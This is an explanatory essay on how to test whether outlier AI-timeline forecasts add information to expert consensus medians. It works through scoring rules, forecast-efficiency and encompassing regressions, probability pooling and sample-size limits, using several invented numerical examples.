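# Do Contrarian AI Forecasts Add Information to the Expert Consensus?

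## What counts as a contrarian forecast, and what it would mean for one to add information

AI forecasters put numbers and dates on future developments in artificial intelligence, such as the score a model will reach on a test by December, the chance that someone builds a human-level system by 2030, or the revenue AI companies will earn next year. Survey organisers, tournament hosts and online platforms collect these forecasts and usually publish each group's median, which has half the forecasts above it and half below. That median (or sometimes the mean) is the group's consensus forecast. A contrarian, or outlier, is someone whose forecast is far from the consensus. Bullish contrarians expect AI to advance much faster than the consensus forecast implies, and sceptical ones expect much slower progress.

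A contrarian forecast adds information if someone who already knows the consensus would predict better by also taking it into account. Testing this requires comparing the contrarian, the consensus and the outcome together, whereas comparing a forecast with the outcome shows only whether it was right. The test also needs enough questions to tell knowledge from luck, because a forecaster who beat the consensus on one famous question may have nothing more to offer. Even a forecaster who is usually less accurate than the consensus may know something the group has missed.

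### Several consensuses

Experts have no single consensus forecast for AI. Researchers in a large 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outperform people at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares that date with central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes.

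The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers each month. It also surveys superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts both groups' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) around mid-century. Enthusiasts expect it much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people who chose to answer a forecasting survey, which most of them found through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

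| Group | When they answered | Milestone | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Prediction markets | early 2026 | AGI, definitions vary | 2030s | Sarma and colleagues |
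| Self-selected enthusiasts | 2024–25 | HLMI | 2030 | Epoch AI |

These dates do not all describe the same event. LEAP's AGI must outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, while HLMI covers every task, including physical ones. Wording also matters a great deal. The researchers who gave 2047 for HLMI gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing. But Sarma and colleagues think definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

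### Contrarian to whom

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is a bullish contrarian by the standard of LEAP's experts. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he gives more than a 50% chance to an "intelligence explosion" before 2029, in which AI speeds up AI research until it surpasses every human expert. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo also co-wrote, puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Part of the gap with LEAP may come from news that arrived between the two forecasts, so a fair comparison would use forecasts from the same date. LEAP's panel answered in spring, while Lifland and colleagues wrote in November, after a report of faster progress at Anthropic had moved their estimates.

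Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Tesla, is a sceptical example. In October 2025, he expected AGI to take about a decade and called this timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions (Fortune, 2025). His forecast is sceptical compared with those of the enthusiasts in the table, but bullish compared with the researchers' 2047. Karpathy recognised this, and Schwarz, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, quotes him describing the same timeline as "still quite optimistic" next to those of AI sceptics. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, also falls between the two groups. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is later than Kokotajlo's forecast but earlier than that of LEAP's experts.

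A forecaster's reputation can be a misleading guide to whether a forecast is contrarian. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recounts that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to forecast AI's 2026 results in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054. Schmidt's forecast was contrarian relative to that consensus, while Marcus, though famous as a sceptic, sided with the majority.

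People also change their minds, so it is safer to apply the word "contrarian" to a dated forecast than to a person. The podcast host Wiblin notes that in late 2025 Karpathy went from calling AI agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" within two months.

How far a forecast must be from the median to count as contrarian depends on how much the group disagrees. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a median chance of 60% that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter 30% or less. A forecast of 82% was therefore well above the median but not unusual in the group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar pattern for a hard programming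 benchmark, where median forecasts were low but a quarter of superforecasters expected scores of at least 60% by 2030. It is sensible to set the threshold in units of the group's spread and to use the same threshold above and below the median.

### Point, probability and date forecasts

A point forecast is a single number. For example, LEAP's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. To score a point forecast, you subtract it from the true value and usually square the result, so that large misses count for more.

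A probability forecast gives the chance that something happens. A date forecast gives the year in which it happens, or the year by which it has, say, a 50% chance of happening. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, calls these the fixed-years framing (how likely is it by 2040?) and the fixed-probabilities framing (by what year is it 50% likely?). Both ask about the same belief, so the answers should in principle agree, but according to Sarma and colleagues, framing can move the estimated date by ten to fifteen years under the same definition. The estimate also depends on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that researchers supply only three pairs of year and probability for each milestone, so the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then decide how to combine the curves.

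Headline dates can also mislead because some assume that the event will happen. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 *if* that happens. Someone who held both views would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% between 2050 and 2065. Todd points out that *AI 2027* described its authors' modal forecast, the single most likely course of events, and that their median was later. Comparing that mode with another group's median makes them look more extreme than they are.

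### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Two scores are standard for probability forecasts. In both, as defined here, lower is better.

- The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over many questions you take the average.
- The logarithmic score is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened.

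Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, if you believe the chance is *b* and report *p*, your expected score is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *b*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at *p* = *b*. Exaggerating your belief or reporting it too cautiously makes the expected score worse.

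The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports forecasts from a 2022 tournament on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts' is 0.835. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The logarithmic scores are 3.77 for the superforecasters, 2.45 for the experts and 0.69 for a 50% forecast.

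The choice of score matters for contrarians because many of their disputes with the consensus concern unlikely events. If the superforecasters had said 0.1%, their Brier score would hardly have changed (0.998), but their logarithmic score would have risen to 6.91. If AI had missed the gold, the superforecasters would have scored better than the experts on both measures.

### Three different claims

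People who praise a contrarian may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different. They may mean that the contrarian was right once, is more accurate on average, or makes forecasts that improve a prediction that already uses the consensus.

A contrarian can be right about one dramatic event and still forecast worse than the consensus overall. If the consensus gives each of ten dramatic advances a 5% chance, a bull gives each 60%, and only one happens, the bull's average Brier score is 0.34 against 0.09 for the consensus (lower is better). But on the advance that happened, the bull scores 0.16 against 0.90 for the consensus, and becomes famous for it. A sceptic who expects every advance to fail can become famous in the same way, for the one that fails in a decade when most succeed.

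A forecaster can add information without being accurate. The table below gives invented errors, in percentage points, for forecasts of four benchmark scores. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| | Consensus | Ada | Ben | 80% consensus, 20% Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −10 | +20 | 0 | −4 |
| Question 2 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −12 |
| Question 3 | +10 | +20 | +20 | +12 |
| Question 4 | +10 | −20 | 0 | +4 |
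| Mean squared error | 100 | 400 | 200 | 80 |

Ada is the worst forecaster in the table and misses by twice as much as the consensus on every question, yet giving Ada a fifth of the weight cuts the mean squared error from 100 to 80. Ben does better than Ada and is exactly right on two of the four questions, but every mixture of Ben and the consensus is worse than the consensus alone. Adding Ada helps because Ada's largest departures from the consensus, on questions 1 and 4, are in the direction the consensus needed to move. Ben's departures are in the right direction as often as the wrong one, and by equal amounts, so they add only noise.

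The weight on Ada's forecasts also has to be right. A plain average of Ada's forecasts and the consensus has an error of 125, which is worse than the consensus alone. Nobody knows the best weight before the outcomes are known, so economists estimate it from past forecasts using encompassing regressions.

Research on group judgement supports the idea that a weak forecaster can help a group. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows mathematically that the best judge to add to a group is the one who differs most from the others, and that this can be a less skilled judge. The paper compares the choice to buying an asset that does well when the rest of the portfolio does badly. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 language models on 254 prediction-market questions. A method that used earlier questions to learn how to weight the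 models beat every individual model, as well as simple means and the median. Douven attributes the gain to combining diverse answers.

A forecast doesn't add information just by differing from the consensus, though. In the forecasts that *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) examines, the group's error tended to be larger where individual estimates were more spread out. Hard questions probably both increase disagreement and mislead people.

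Whether a contrarian forecast adds information also depends on how the consensus is computed. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) compares methods that treat disagreement as random error with a method that treats it as a sign that people know different things. The first kind stopped improving beyond about 30 forecasters, while the alternative kept improving as more were added. A contrarian might therefore improve on a simple median without knowing anything the group doesn't collectively know.

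### Naming the contrarians in advance

Anyone who tests contrarians has to pick them before the outcomes are known, because some people will be right by luck. If 421 people answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 13 of them would get all five right. Someone who interviewed only those 13 would see perfect records, even though every answer was a guess.

Epoch AI avoided this by grouping its respondents by the HLMI dates they gave in the survey, then comparing their scores on what happened in 2025. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Selecting the most accurate respondents afterwards would have favoured bulls on the revenue question and sceptics on the question about public concern. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the true figure was $30.4 billion.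 The same respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

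## The tests economists use: encompassing and rationality

Economists have tested published forecasts of growth, inflation and recessions since at least the 1960s, and their methods also apply to AI forecasts. Tests of rationality, or efficiency, check whether a forecaster's errors were predictable from what the forecaster already knew. Encompassing tests estimate how much weight each of two forecasters deserves when their forecasts are combined. Only an encompassing test can show that a contrarian adds information to the consensus. But its results are easy to misread without the efficiency tests, because if the consensus always errs in the same direction, a contrarian can look well informed merely by departing from it in the opposite direction.

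### Predictable errors

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, set out the standard efficiency test, which fits a straight line to a forecaster's record:

*y* = *a* + *bf* + *v*

Here *y* is the outcome, *f* is the forecast and *v* is the difference between the outcome and the line. An efficient forecaster's line has an intercept (*a*) of 0 and a slope (*b*) of 1, so the best guess of the outcome, given the forecast, is the forecast itself. The test checks both conditions at once.

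If the intercept is 10 and the slope is 1, the forecasts are always about 10 too low. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. Suppose the outcome averages 35 when someone forecasts 20, and 65 when they forecast 80. This forecaster is right on average if the two forecasts are equally common, but the line has an intercept of 25 and a slope of 0.5. Anyone who knows this can improve a forecast of 80 by changing it to 65.

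Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into the part due to bias, the part due to the wrong slope, and the rest:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + (1 − *b*)² × variance of *f* + variance of *v*

Correcting the forecasts removes everything except the last term. One set of forecasts of US consumer spending from 1953 to 1963 was too low by an average of $8.8 billion a year. Bias made up 76% of the mean squared error and the slope another 12%, so a simple correction would have removed almost nine tenths of it. That correction is calculated with hindsight, but Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, corrects each forecast using only the person's earlier forecasts and outcomes, which the forecaster could have done at the time.

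Clements calls a forecast efficient if it equals the expected outcome given what that forecaster knew, so someone with poor information can pass the test by making modest use of it. A contrarian with useful information can also fail the test by exaggerating it. Suppose experience suggests a benchmark score of about 40, with a variance of 100, and a contrarian has private evidence pointing to 80, with a noise variance of 300. The evidence should get a weight of 100/(100 + 300), or one quarter, so the efficient forecast is 50. If the contrarian forecasts 80 instead, and does the same over many such questions, the slope would be about 0.25 and the test would reject efficiency even though the forecasts are useful.

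Failing the test doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational, either. Clements points out that failure implies irrationality only if forecasters treat errors in both directions as equally bad and have no strategic reason to move towards or away from the crowd. A commentator who gains attention from bold predictions may publish a number more extreme than the one they believe, and a cautious employee may publish a less extreme one.

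The outcome has to be on the left of the equation, because reversing it makes good forecasts look biased. Mincer and Zarnowitz show that efficient forecasts understate changes, since outcomes include surprises that forecasts can't anticipate. Suppose an efficient consensus predicts the yearly gain on a benchmark. Its forecasts average 10 points with a standard deviation of 3, and its errors have a standard deviation of 4. The gains then have a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². If everything is normally distributed, the consensus will have predicted an average gain of 13.6 points in years when the score rises by 20, and 6.4 in years when it doesn't rise at all. Lists of AI breakthroughs that the consensus underestimated, or of disappointments that it overestimated, are therefore weak evidence of bias.

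### Predictable revisions

The Mincer-Zarnowitz test requires outcomes, and the outcomes of many AI forecasts are decades away. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a condition that economists can check before the outcome is known. When someone updates a forecast of the same event over time, past revisions should not predict the next one. A person who expects to raise the forecast next month has a reason to raise it today. Nordhaus relates this to the efficiency of financial markets, where prices should already reflect what traders expect.

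The condition follows from the definition of an efficient forecast, which is the expected outcome given what the forecaster knows at the time. If today's forecast is *f*₁ and next month's is *f*₂, then *f*₁ is the average of the values *f*₂ might take, weighted by their probabilities. The expected revision, *f*₂ − *f*₁, is therefore zero.

Efficient forecasts can still move a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance and expects news that has a one-in-five chance of raising the forecast to 60% and will otherwise lower it to 10%. The expected new forecast is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, so the condition holds. But a forecaster whose upward revisions tend to follow other upward revisions is absorbing news too slowly, and one whose revisions tend to reverse is overreacting. Nordhaus found positive correlations between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests on economic and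 energy forecasts.

A contrarian can exploit a slow consensus without knowing anything about AI. If the consensus rises by 5 points this quarter, and each move is usually followed by a smaller one in the same direction, a contrarian who adds a few points to the latest figure would tend to be more accurate than the consensus. But anyone with the full history of the consensus could have made the same forecast.

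Clements's 2019 draft of the same paper describes a test by Patton and Timmermann that combines the two approaches. It splits the final forecast into the first forecast and each later revision, then regresses the outcome on these pieces. If the forecasts are efficient, every coefficient is 1. A coefficient of 1.5 on the latest revision would mean that the forecaster moved in the right direction but should have moved 50% further. Patton and Timmermann also suggest using a later forecast in place of the outcome, which makes it possible to test AI timelines before anyone builds the technology. That version checks only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another, not whether they are accurate.

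### The best weight on an outlier

Neither of these tests compares a contrarian with the consensus. To make that comparison, economists start from a 1969 article by Bates and Granger. In *Combining Forecasts*, Wallis (2011) credits that article with the first general analysis of how to combine two forecasts.

Suppose that the consensus and an outlier are both right on average. Their errors have standard deviations σc and σo, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the outlier gets a weight of *w* and the consensus gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is:

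(1 − *w*)²σc² + *w*²σo² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσcσo

The variance is smallest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero, which gives the best weight on the outlier:

*w* = (σc² − ρσcσo) / (σc² + σo² − 2ρσcσo)

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. It is positive unless the gap never changes, so the sign of the weight depends on the numerator. The outlier gets a positive weight if ρ is below σc/σo. An outlier whose errors are twice as large as those of the consensus can help only if the correlation is below 0.5. The table uses σc = 10 and σo = 20.

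| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the outlier | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.26 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | −0.08 | 9.9 |

Ada, the inaccurate forecaster who improved the consensus in the earlier example, matches the row with a correlation of 0, so her best weight was a fifth. Ben's errors were smaller, with a standard deviation of 14.1, but their correlation with the consensus errors was 0.71. This is exactly 10/14.1, so his best weight was zero.

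The gains are often small. At a correlation of 0.3, an outlier who adds information cuts the typical error by only 2%, which would be very hard to detect on a few dozen questions.

A negative weight means the best forecast lies on the opposite side of the consensus from the outlier's. At a correlation of 0.6, the outlier tends to make the same mistakes as the consensus, but larger, so moving the consensus forecast slightly away from the outlier's improves it. Someone who knew this in advance could therefore use the outlier's forecasts to improve on the consensus.

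Even a good forecast can get a negative weight. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, found this when they compared two commercial firms' forecasts of US output with a survey of economists taken later in the quarter. They suggest this could happen if a firm uses all the news available early in the quarter, but only a third of the survey's respondents take account of later news. The survey average then moves only a third as far from the firm's forecast as it should. The best prediction triples that movement by giving the survey a weight of 3 and the firm a weight of −2. The same could happen with an AI survey taken just after the release of a much stronger model, if most respondents hadn't yet considered it.

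### The encompassing regression

To estimate the best weight from past questions, call the consensus *c* and the outlier's forecast *o*. If the best prediction is (1 − λ)*c* + λ*o* plus a constant α, subtracting *c* from both sides gives:

*y* − *c* = α + λ(*o* − *c*) + ε

The left side is the consensus error, and *o* − *c* is the outlier's distance from the consensus. A positive λ means that the further the outlier was above the consensus, the further above it the outcome tended to be. Least squares estimates λ as the covariance of the consensus error and *o* − *c*, divided by the variance of *o* − *c*, which is the same weight as in the Bates-Granger formula.

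If λ is 0, the consensus encompasses the outlier, and if λ is 1, the outlier encompasses the consensus. *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998) likewise says that one forecast encompasses another if it should get all the weight in the combination. The paper also finds that the usual regression test is unreliable when errors aren't normally distributed, which is a concern for AI forecasts because a few of their errors can be enormous.

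Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, compare this regression with two alternatives.

- Chong and Hendry (1986) regress the consensus error on the outlier's forecast: *y* − *c* = α + λ*o* + ε. As The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* explains, an error represents information that a forecast failed to capture, so the regression checks whether the other forecast captured it.
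- Fair and Shiller let each forecast have its own coefficient: *y* = α + β*c* + γ*o* + ε. The consensus encompasses the outlier if γ is 0, whatever the value of β.

Fair and Shiller object to forcing the two weights to add up to one, because both weights should be zero if both forecasts are pure noise. Clements and Harvey show that the three regressions can disagree when forecasters use their information inefficiently, because the more restrictive versions can reject encompassing even when the outlier adds no information. They recommend Fair and Shiller's version. It has one more coefficient to estimate, which is a drawback for AI because few contrarians have left a long record.

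Mincer and Zarnowitz had already run a similar comparison between business forecasts and trend extrapolation. One set of forecasts for the level of US gross national product had a mean squared error 18% higher than the extrapolation's, but still accounted for about a third of the variation that the extrapolation had missed. The comparison covers only 11 years, so that share is uncertain.

### Consensus bias and question-specific information

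The constant α determines what kind of knowledge gives a contrarian a positive weight. In the invented example below, the consensus is too low on all four questions, by 10 points on average. Carla, an outlier, is always 15 points above the consensus. Dan, another outlier, is 5 points above it on two questions and 25 points above it on the other two. The last two columns show the errors that remain after making the best use of each outlier's forecasts.

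| | Outcome minus consensus | Carla minus consensus | Dan minus consensus | Error left, using Carla | Error left, using Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2 | 15 | 5 | −8 | −1 |
| Question 2 | 18 | 15 | 25 | 8 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 4 | 15 | 5 | −6 | 1 |
| Question 4 | 16 | 15 | 25 | 6 | −1 |
| Mean squared error | 150 | | | 50 | 1 |

Without an intercept, the regression gives Carla a λ of 0.67 and Dan a λ of 0.68. They appear equally informative, although only Dan's forecasts make it possible to predict the outcomes almost perfectly.

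With an intercept, Dan's λ is 0.7, but the regression can't estimate Carla's. Her distance from the consensus never changes, so the regression can't distinguish a weight on Carla from a constant that raises every forecast. Giving Carla a weight of two thirds adds 10 points to the consensus each time, and so does setting α to 10 and her weight to zero.

Unless she was just lucky, Carla had information before the questions resolved. She knew that the consensus was too low, and a reader who gave her forecasts the right weight would have cut the mean squared error from 150 to 50. Once the results are in, however, anyone can calculate the average error and add 10 points to the next consensus forecast. Carla's forecasts are then redundant, because they contained no information about individual questions, such as a sign that questions 2 and 4 would bring the big surprises.

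It is also harder to rule out luck in Carla's case. Her four forecasts all express the belief that AI will advance faster than the group expects, so if the same underlying trend drives all four outcomes, she may in effect have made only one successful prediction. The same problem arises during a period of slow progress for a sceptic whose forecasts are always 15 points below the consensus.

Carla would have a stronger claim if she noticed when the bias went away, because knowing when the consensus is biased is more useful than knowing only that it was biased in the past. Suppose the consensus's errors on the next four questions are −8, 8, −6 and 6, which average zero, and Carla now agrees with the consensus. Her gap is then 15 on the first four questions and 0 on the next four. The regression can now estimate her λ even with an intercept, and the estimate is 0.67.

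If Carla stays 15 points above the consensus, though, following her as before raises the mean squared error on the new questions from 50 to 150. A reader who dropped Carla but kept adding 10 points would have the same error. An estimated correction helps only while the pattern it was estimated from lasts. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, argue that when the process that produces the outcomes changes, a plain average of forecasts may do better than a combination that uses estimated weights.

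The intercept in Dan's regression is −0.5, which might suggest that the consensus had almost no bias. In fact Dan's average gap of 15 points, multiplied by 0.7, is already absorbing it. Subtracting Dan's average gap first separates the two kinds of information:

*y* − *c* = 10 + 0.7 × (Dan's gap − 15) + ε

The 10 is now the consensus bias, and λ is still 0.7. A fair test of a contrarian should report both numbers.

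A contrarian can also seem to have question-specific information just by exaggerating the consensus. For example, the consensus might expect gains of 10 and 20 points on two benchmarks where the true gains are 20 and 40. A bull who adds half to every consensus forecast would predict 15 and 30. The bull's gap from the consensus is largest where the consensus is most wrong, so the regression gives a λ of 2, even with an intercept, although the bull only multiplied the consensus by 1.5. Fair and Shiller's regression guards against this by giving the consensus its own slope. When two forecasts are perfectly correlated, as these are, it can't assign them separate weights, just as the simpler regression couldn't separate Carla from a constant.

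Economists usually run these regressions on one variable over many quarters, whereas AI forecasts cover test scores, revenues, dates and opinion polls. An analyst has to put these on a common scale, for instance by dividing each gap by the spread of the group's forecasts, and make a positive gap always mean faster progress or a larger impact. The median respondent erred in opposite directions on Epoch AI's questions about revenue and public concern, so a bull who raised every forecast would have improved on the median for one question and done worse on the other. Correcting both errors would have required information specific to each question.

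### How efficient forecasters can leave information unused

Wallis, developing an argument by Granger, shows that a group's average forecast can be inefficient even when every member's forecast is efficient. The inefficiency arises when members have both shared and private information. An outsider could therefore improve the average forecast of even a competent group.

Suppose ten forecasters see the same public signal, such as a new set of benchmark results, and each also has one private signal. The signals have independent errors, each with a variance of 1. Each forecaster sensibly averages their two signals, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5. Averaging the ten forecasts reduces the error to 0.275, but someone who saw all eleven signals would weight them equally and reduce it to 0.09. The group's mean gives half its weight to the public signal because all ten forecasters relied on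 it, whereas the optimal weight is one eleventh.

A contrarian who ignores the public signal and relies entirely on a new private one has a mean squared error of 1, worse than any member's. Yet the Bates-Granger formula gives the contrarian's forecast a weight of 0.275/(0.275 + 1), or 0.22, and including it lowers the combined forecast's error from 0.275 to 0.216. An eleventh conventional forecaster, who averaged the public signal with a new private signal, would have half the contrarian's mean squared error but would get a weight of only 0.09.

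This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect contrarians to add information, but it applies only if they have independent evidence. Someone who reads the same benchmark results and reacts more strongly to them gives even more weight to the signal the group already overuses.

### Encompassing for probabilities

The Brier score is a squared error, so the encompassing regression also works on yes-or-no questions, where *c* and *o* are probabilities and *y* is 1 or 0. Clements and Harvey developed encompassing tests for both the Brier and the logarithmic score. In their theoretical comparisons, the two scores give the same result on whether one forecast encompasses another, but the results can differ on real data because the logarithmic score penalises large misses more heavily.

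Clements and Harvey demonstrated the tests on two models of US recessions, one based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates and the other on oil prices. Both had helped to explain recessions in data from before 1980. In forecasts for the 80 quarters from 1980 to 1999, the interest-rate model clearly added information to the oil-price model, but the evidence for the reverse was not significant at the usual 5% level. It came close under the logarithmic score, with a p-value of 0.06, but that version of the test tends to produce too many false positives in small samples. The results show that an indicator can have some predictive power and still add little to a better one.

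These tests assume that the best combination is a weighted average of the probabilities, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes as the most common method. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated and needs a further correction.

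To see why, suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise it to 80%. Any average of their forecasts is 80%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1, so the two together justify odds of 16:1, or 94%.

Log-odds make this easier to handle. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds, written *L*(*p*), are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. Independent evidence adds up on this scale, since 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77, or 16:1. The encompassing regression becomes:

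*L*(*p*) = α + β*L*(*c*) + γ*L*(*o*)

Here *p* is the combined probability. Logistic regression finds the values of α, β and γ that give the best logarithmic score on past questions, and the consensus encompasses the outlier if γ is 0. Clements and Harvey credit Kamstra and Kennedy (1998) with combining forecasts by logit regression. In the example with two forecasters, β and γ should both be 1, so forcing the weights to add up to one would again be a mistake.

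The intercept again captures a consistent bias, but as a multiple of the odds. If α is 1.1, the combination triples the odds, which turns a 5% consensus into 14% and a 50% consensus into 75%. Adding a fixed number of percentage points instead could produce probabilities above 100%. Like Carla, a bull who always triples the consensus odds, or a sceptic who always divides them by three, adds no information about individual questions.

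The choice of scale matters a lot for unlikely events. Suppose a bull gives an event a 60% chance and deserves a weight of 0.2, and the consensus deserves 0.8. If the consensus is 5%, averaging the probabilities gives 16% and averaging the log-odds gives 9%. If the consensus is 0.1%, averaging the probabilities still gives 12%, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.4%, because a probability very close to zero has a large effect on the average only on the log-odds scale.

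Wallis notes that the second method, logarithmic pooling, has the advantage of giving the same answer whether an analyst updates on new evidence before or after combining the forecasts. This isn't true of a weighted average of probabilities. But nobody knows which method is best for a given set of forecasts, and *Combining probability forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2011) shows that whether one forecast appears to encompass the other can depend on the method. An analyst should therefore choose the method before seeing the outcomes and use it for both bulls and sceptics.

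Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so they need a separate rule. Replacing 0% with 1% gives log-odds of −4.6, and replacing it with 0.1% gives −6.9. If a sceptic often answers 0%, this choice alone can change the estimate of how much information the sceptic's forecasts add.

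## What small samples and rare turning points do to the tests

### How many questions a test needs

One outlier in the earlier table has errors that are twice as large as those of the consensus and have a correlation of 0.3 with them. Giving this outlier the best weight, 0.105, cuts the error variance from 100 to 95.8. An analyst would need about 180 independent questions to have a good chance of detecting that improvement.

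The estimate of λ varies from one sample of questions to another. With *n* independent questions, its standard error is:

√(95.8 / (380*n*)) = 0.502 / √*n*

Here 95.8 is the variance that remains after the best combination, and 380 is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts (100 + 400 − 2 × 0.3 × 10 × 20). An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of a significant estimate, the true λ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean. Setting 0.105 equal to 2.80 × 0.502/√*n* gives *n* ≈ 180. A one-sided test, which can detect only positive weights, would need about 140.

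The number rises steeply as the outlier's errors become more like those of the consensus.

| Correlation between the errors | Error variance of the best combination | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | about 30 |
| 0.3 | 95.8 | about 180 |
| 0.4 | 98.8 | about 660 |

With 40 questions, the test has only a 26% chance of detecting the outlier in the middle row. An estimate must reach 0.156 to be significant, so any significant estimate would overstate the true weight by almost half or more.

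Tests of yes-or-no forecasts also need large samples. In simulations by Clements and Harvey, the outcome depended equally on two indicators, and each forecaster saw only one. The second forecaster was therefore much more useful than the outlier above, but the Brier-score test that Clements and Harvey recommend detected the extra information in only 25% of samples with 25 questions, 40% with 50, 63% with 100 and 88% with 200. When the second forecast added nothing, the logarithmic version of the test gave a false positive in about 11% of samples with 25 questions, instead of 5%.

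It takes just as much data to show that one forecaster is more accurate than another. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of forecasting records to see how large a difference must be to be significant. With 20 forecasts and unrelated errors, one forecaster's error variance must be less than half the other's. Showing that a 20% reduction in mean squared error is significant typically takes more than 100 forecasts. Fewer are enough if the two forecasters' errors are highly correlated, because shared errors cancel out in the comparison.

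A single unusual case can also determine the result. Ashley describes two models of US wheat consumption, one using Chicago prices and the other Kansas City prices. Over 16 quarters, the Kansas City model had a 19% lower mean squared error, and the difference appeared significant, with a p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. But both models had made an enormous error in one quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the improvement fell to 15% and the p-value rose to about 0.08.

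### Questions that share a trend

These calculations assume independent questions, whereas a faster or slower year for AI affects many questions at once. Suppose an analyst averages the difference between a bull's score and the consensus score over *n* questions. Each difference has variance *s*², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is:

(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

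With *m* independent questions it would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation *r* is 0.2, 40 questions count as 40/8.8, or about 4.5, independent questions. A thousand count as 4.98, and no number can count as more than 1/*r*, or 5. Even a correlation of 0.02 reduces 40 questions to about 22. More benchmarks from the same year therefore add little, while questions from other years, or about outcomes with different causes, add much more.

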